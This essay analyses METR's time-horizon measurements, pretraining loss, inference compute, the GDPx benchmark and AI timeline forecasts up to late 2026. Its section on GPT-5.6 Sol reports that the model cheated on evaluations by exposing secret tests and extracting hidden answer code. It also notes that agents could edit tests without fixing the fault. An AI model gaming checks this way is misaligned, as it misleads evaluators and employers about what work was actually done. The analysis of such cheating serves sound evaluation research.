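METR first estimated that the horizon was doubling every seven months. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had thought the horizon could reach eight hours by then if developers got much larger training runs to work. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress had sped up, but several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had not produced a very large jump. By April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead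 (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had cut their estimates of the doubling time to between 4 and 4.5 months.

Soon afterwards, METR's tasks became too short to measure the most capable models reliably. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in METR's tests, and METR considers readings above that level unreliable because few of its original tasks are that long. On 20 November 2026, METR released an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Some abilities were still improving exponentially.

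The human completion times for the new tasks are estimates. This is hard to avoid, since paying several experts to spend months on each task would be slow and expensive, but it makes the longest time horizons on the chart less reliable than the shortest. If METR overestimated the length of its hardest tasks by a factor of two, the horizons of the best models would be about twice as long as they should be.

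### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Toby Ord's simple model of long tasks assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. If so, the horizon for 50% success should be $\ln 0.5/\ln 0.8$, or about 3.1, times the horizon for 80% success, however good the agent is. This prediction can be tested against METR's data. The 2025 figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a collection of forum posts, and those for Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's first measurement of that model.

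| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | any | any | 3.1 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |

The prediction fails, and by more for each later model. METR's curve has a second parameter, $\beta$, for how steeply success falls with length:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/t_{50})^{\beta}}$$

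A ratio of 10.7 implies a $\beta$ of about 0.58. The next table compares this curve with one that assumes a constant failure rate, with both set to 50% success at Claude Opus 4.5's horizon. The first and last rows are extrapolations.

| Human time for the task | Success at a constant failure rate | Success on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 99.5% | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 4 h 49 min | 50% | 50% |
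| 20 hours | 6% | 30% |

An agent like this does worse on short tasks than Ord's model predicts and better on long ones. One reason may be that the time a task takes a human is a poor measure of how hard it is for a language model. A language model might always fail a certain ten-minute task and nearly always complete a certain ten-hour one. Averaged over tasks that vary this much in difficulty, the success rate falls slowly with length even if errors compound at a constant rate within each task. Agents that catch their own mistakes would also do better than expected on long tasks. The ratio alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

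Both sides can cite these numbers. LeCun's argument implies that success should collapse on long tasks, but it declines much more gently. However, from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled while the 80% horizon rose by only about a third. Someone who needs work to be right four times out of five would have noticed far less progress in 2025 than the 50% horizon suggests.

Gary Marcus has criticised METR's 50% success threshold, and few employers would keep someone who failed half of their assignments. The threshold has a statistical justification, because a limited number of attempts can locate the middle of a success curve more precisely than its ends. An estimate of the 99% horizon would depend heavily on a few faulty or ambiguous tasks. Whether 50% is good enough in practice depends on how easily someone can check the result. That rate is high enough for proofs that Lean can verify,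 but far too low for an agent with access to a customer database.

### The horizon rose while the loss stood still

OpenAI's models are the best ones for comparing performance on long tasks with pretraining, because METR has measured their time horizons and OpenAI has published their losses. In January 2026 METR revised its set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon from 137 minutes to 214. GPT-4's horizon on the revised set is 3.5 minutes, so the horizon grew 61-fold in the 29 months between the two releases, doubling about every five months.

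OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a log-perplexity of about 0.91 for GPT-4. Assuming an irreducible loss of 0.65, GPT-4's reducible loss was 0.26. If failure rates fell in proportion to reducible loss, a 61-fold longer horizon would have required a total loss of about 0.654, but the loss barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

This is strong evidence that progress on long tasks between 2023 and 2025 did not come from pretraining alone. The two measures are fairly comparable because OpenAI measured the losses on code and METR's tasks are mostly software. The most likely other causes are reasoning training, training with tools, and better harnesses.

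The comparison doesn't show that pretraining was unimportant, since the chess experiments suggest that a much weaker base model might have gained little from the same RL.

The figures for 2026 are harder to interpret. The loss of OpenAI's base models fell quickly to about 0.76, which makes it more plausible that pretraining caused some of the progress. According to Transformer, Epoch AI's researchers had expected this, predicting in 2025 that GPT-6 would again use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. But RL and harnesses improved too, and METR's original tasks had become too easy to show whether the horizon was growing faster as the loss fell.

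### When a model cheats on the test

GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June 2026, shows how wide the uncertainty has become. Its base model had a loss of about 0.82, so its horizon should indicate how much the better pretraining helped. But when METR (2026) evaluated the model, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. In some tasks, the model revealed the secret tests by hiding code in a trial submission. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

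METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at about 11 hours when it counted the attempts in which the model cheated as failures, and about 270 hours when it counted them as successes. A third way of scoring them gave about 71 hours. GPT-5's horizon on the same tasks, about ten and a half months earlier, was 214 minutes, so the choice of scoring determines whether the estimates show progress slowing or speeding up.

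| Horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | Doublings since GPT-5 | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 11 hours | 1.6 | 6.5 |
| 71 hours | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 270 hours | 6.2 | 1.7 |

Counting every cheat as a failure probably understates a model's ability, since the model might have been able to do the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with solving a problem it avoided. METR adds that the prompts in its test software can affect how often models cheat. METR also trusts its tasks only up to 16 hours, and the upper two figures are far above that.

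The cheating also matters to employers, because an agent told to make the invoice tests pass could edit the tests without fixing the fault. RL rewards whatever satisfies the checker, so more RL could make this behaviour worse unless developers also improve their checkers. Pretraining is not an obvious remedy, since a more capable model is also better at finding loopholes.

METR depends on the companies for access, and they have some say over what it publishes. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic could review and edit METR's (2026) summary about Claude Opus 5.5, though METR approved the final text.

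### How much the test spends

A horizon also depends on how much inference compute an evaluator allows. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate over the length of a task, gets ten attempts at each task, and has a reliable checker to pick out any success. It then has an even chance of succeeding at tasks that it would complete only 6.7% of the time in a single attempt. Those tasks are 3.9 times as long as its single-attempt horizon, or 7.2 times as long if it gets a hundred attempts. Real gains would be smaller, because a model's repeated attempts at a task often fail for the same reason.

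Checking each part of a long task takes less work than repeating the whole task until it succeeds. At a constant failure rate, an agent completes a task four times as long as its 50% horizon about once in 16 attempts. If somebody can divide the task into four equal parts and check each one, every part takes two attempts on average, and the whole task takes about as much work as two full attempts. This only works when the parts can be checked separately. That is usually possible in a data migration, but a mistake in choosing a research direction may go unnoticed for months.

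Extra compute helps most when the model can use it to build on earlier work. Sinha and colleagues found that having a model answer several times and taking the most common answer barely increased the length of the lists it could add up, whereas longer reasoning increased it greatly. EdgeBench likewise found that one continuous run beat the best of several separate short ones. Two laboratories could therefore get different horizons from the same weights by using different amounts of compute, or by using the same amount differently. This also affects comparisons between models released years apart, since reasoning models use far more tokens per task than GPT-4 did. Part of the 61-fold gain comes from developers being able to put more compute to good use when the model runs.

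Cost becomes important when agents rarely succeed. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, from a Turkish technology site, reports on GDPx, a benchmark of long professional tasks that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in November 2026. Agents had up to eight hours for each task. Claude Opus 5.5 completed the most, 12%, at an average of $51.41 per attempt, or about $430 per completed task. Gemini 4 Carbon completed 10.9% at $16.29 per attempt, or about $150 per completed task. These figures exclude the cost of finding out which attempts failed.

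### Work that no program can check

A success rate of 12% is hard to reconcile with time horizons of 16 hours or more. GDPx covers eleven fields, including chip design, law and finance, and requires agents to find what they need in realistic working environments. A financial task may involve thousands of files. No model completed any legal tasks, and only Gemini 4 Carbon completed any financial ones.

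The low scores partly reflect how SemiAnalysis built the test. The tasks come from 14 start-ups that sell training data to AI companies and benefit if a benchmark exposes gaps their data could fill. Safety filters also lowered some models' scores. Without the three fields where the filters intervened most, GPT-6 Astra would have come first. Still, refusals in biology can't explain the zeros in law. The more likely explanation is that METR's original tasks suited language models unusually well because they were self-contained, mostly about software and easy to score.

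METR recently evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on just five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible and a test of judging conceptual arguments. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and frequent critic of AI benchmarks, said he wasn't surprised that models do badly on open-ended tasks and welcomed METR's more creative tests.

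A simple explanation for this divide is that RL works best where a program can check the answer. Pretraining is the more plausible source of judgment, because its text includes people weighing arguments in every field. If models remain poor at judgment as developers keep lowering the pretraining loss, that would count against the view that better prediction produces every ability. The designs that METR's staff rejected came from public models, some with much better base models than GPT-4's, which is mild early evidence against that view.

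In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks like METR's greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He relies on data from inside OpenAI and Google. Between June and October 2026, the length of the research tasks that OpenAI's models completed for its staff at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. He attributes the gap to how benchmark tasks are selected. A benchmark needs tasks whose success can be checked mechanically, and those tend to be the tidiest.

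This is probably the best evidence against reading METR's trend as a forecast about jobs, because it concerns work that somebody wanted done. But it covers only a few months, and Naam has little data from Anthropic, which has released less than OpenAI. Staff may also give a better model harder and vaguer tasks, which would make its success rate on tasks of a given length rise more slowly than its ability. Since METR's 80% horizon also rose slowly in 2025, some of the gap between the charts and real work may come from the choice of success rate.

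### What forecasters build on the trend

The AI Futures Project has relied on METR's horizon more openly than most forecasters, and its forecasts show how much has to be assumed beyond the trend to get a date. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues called the horizon the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. They wanted to predict the arrival of an automated coder, an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. Kokotajlo assumed that this would take an 80% horizon of one year of human work, down from the three years he had assumed before. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

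The doubling rate matters even more. A working year of 2,000 hours is about 12 doublings from Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes in November 2025. An agent would reach it in late 2029 if each doubling took four months, and in late 2032 if each took seven. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028, which requires the doublings to speed up. Progress had already fallen short of the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. A commenter on tdo's post noted in August 2025 that the scenario's accelerating curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year, which is about nine times Claude Opus 4.5's.

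By August 2026 the group favored the measure less. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers' work.

Their November forecast depends mainly on a different kind of evidence, the findings of four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. The researchers concluded that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define such a researcher as AI that a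 company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in models' research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research that AI does at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |

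The agreement among these results is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them depend on the same few months at one company. The full model gives the weakest support for an early date. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Keeping only the runs that match the new figure leaves all the model's other assumptions in place, even though its forecast had just missed badly. Lifland and colleagues are looking for what went wrong with the model and call that analysis highly preliminary.

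Outsiders can't check the evidence either, because Anthropic redacted the most important data in METR's report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the data could help competitors. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know exactly how much. The report also measures progress by scores on well-specified tests, so it has the same limitation as METR's original tasks.

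thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds the doubled pace unsurprising. He notes, however, that the public models alone could support a different story, of one large step with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Although he takes the danger seriously, he puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

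METR's horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, both began to rise faster in 2024. A sceptical forum post, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, suggests that both may share a measurement artefact, since the choice of benchmarks depends partly on the models available at the time, although many people treat the two rises as independent confirmations of faster progress. A unit of either measure also needn't represent the same amount of ability at the top of the scale as at the bottom. METR's horizon has the advantage that its unit, human time, means something outside the test, but doubling it from one minute to two may be a quite different achievement from doubling it from one month to two.

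None of these forecasts separates the effect of pretraining from everything else. The faster progress that METR found at Anthropic began around October 2025, a few months before OpenAI's losses started to fall. Better pretraining at both companies could explain part of it, but so could more RL. The missing evidence may already exist, since Nathan Calvin, quoted by thezvi, strongly suspects that the unredacted report contains loss figures for Anthropic's models. Calvin works on AI policy and has no inside information. Jakub Pachocki expects automated research to have its largest effect on pretraining, and writes in OpenAI's post that AI could conceivably produce an avalanche of fundamental advances in it as soon as 2027.

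Toby Ord instead expects an appreciable slowdown from 2027, which fits his argument that each further gain from pretraining or RL costs far more than the last. The two forecasts differ mainly on whether AI will find better methods before the old ones become too expensive.

Most experts outside this circle expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, before METR's report. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists and, if so, expected it in 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, was 2047. The institute's demanding definition can't explain a gap of two decades. It requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, but the AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65%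 chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The institute also says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.
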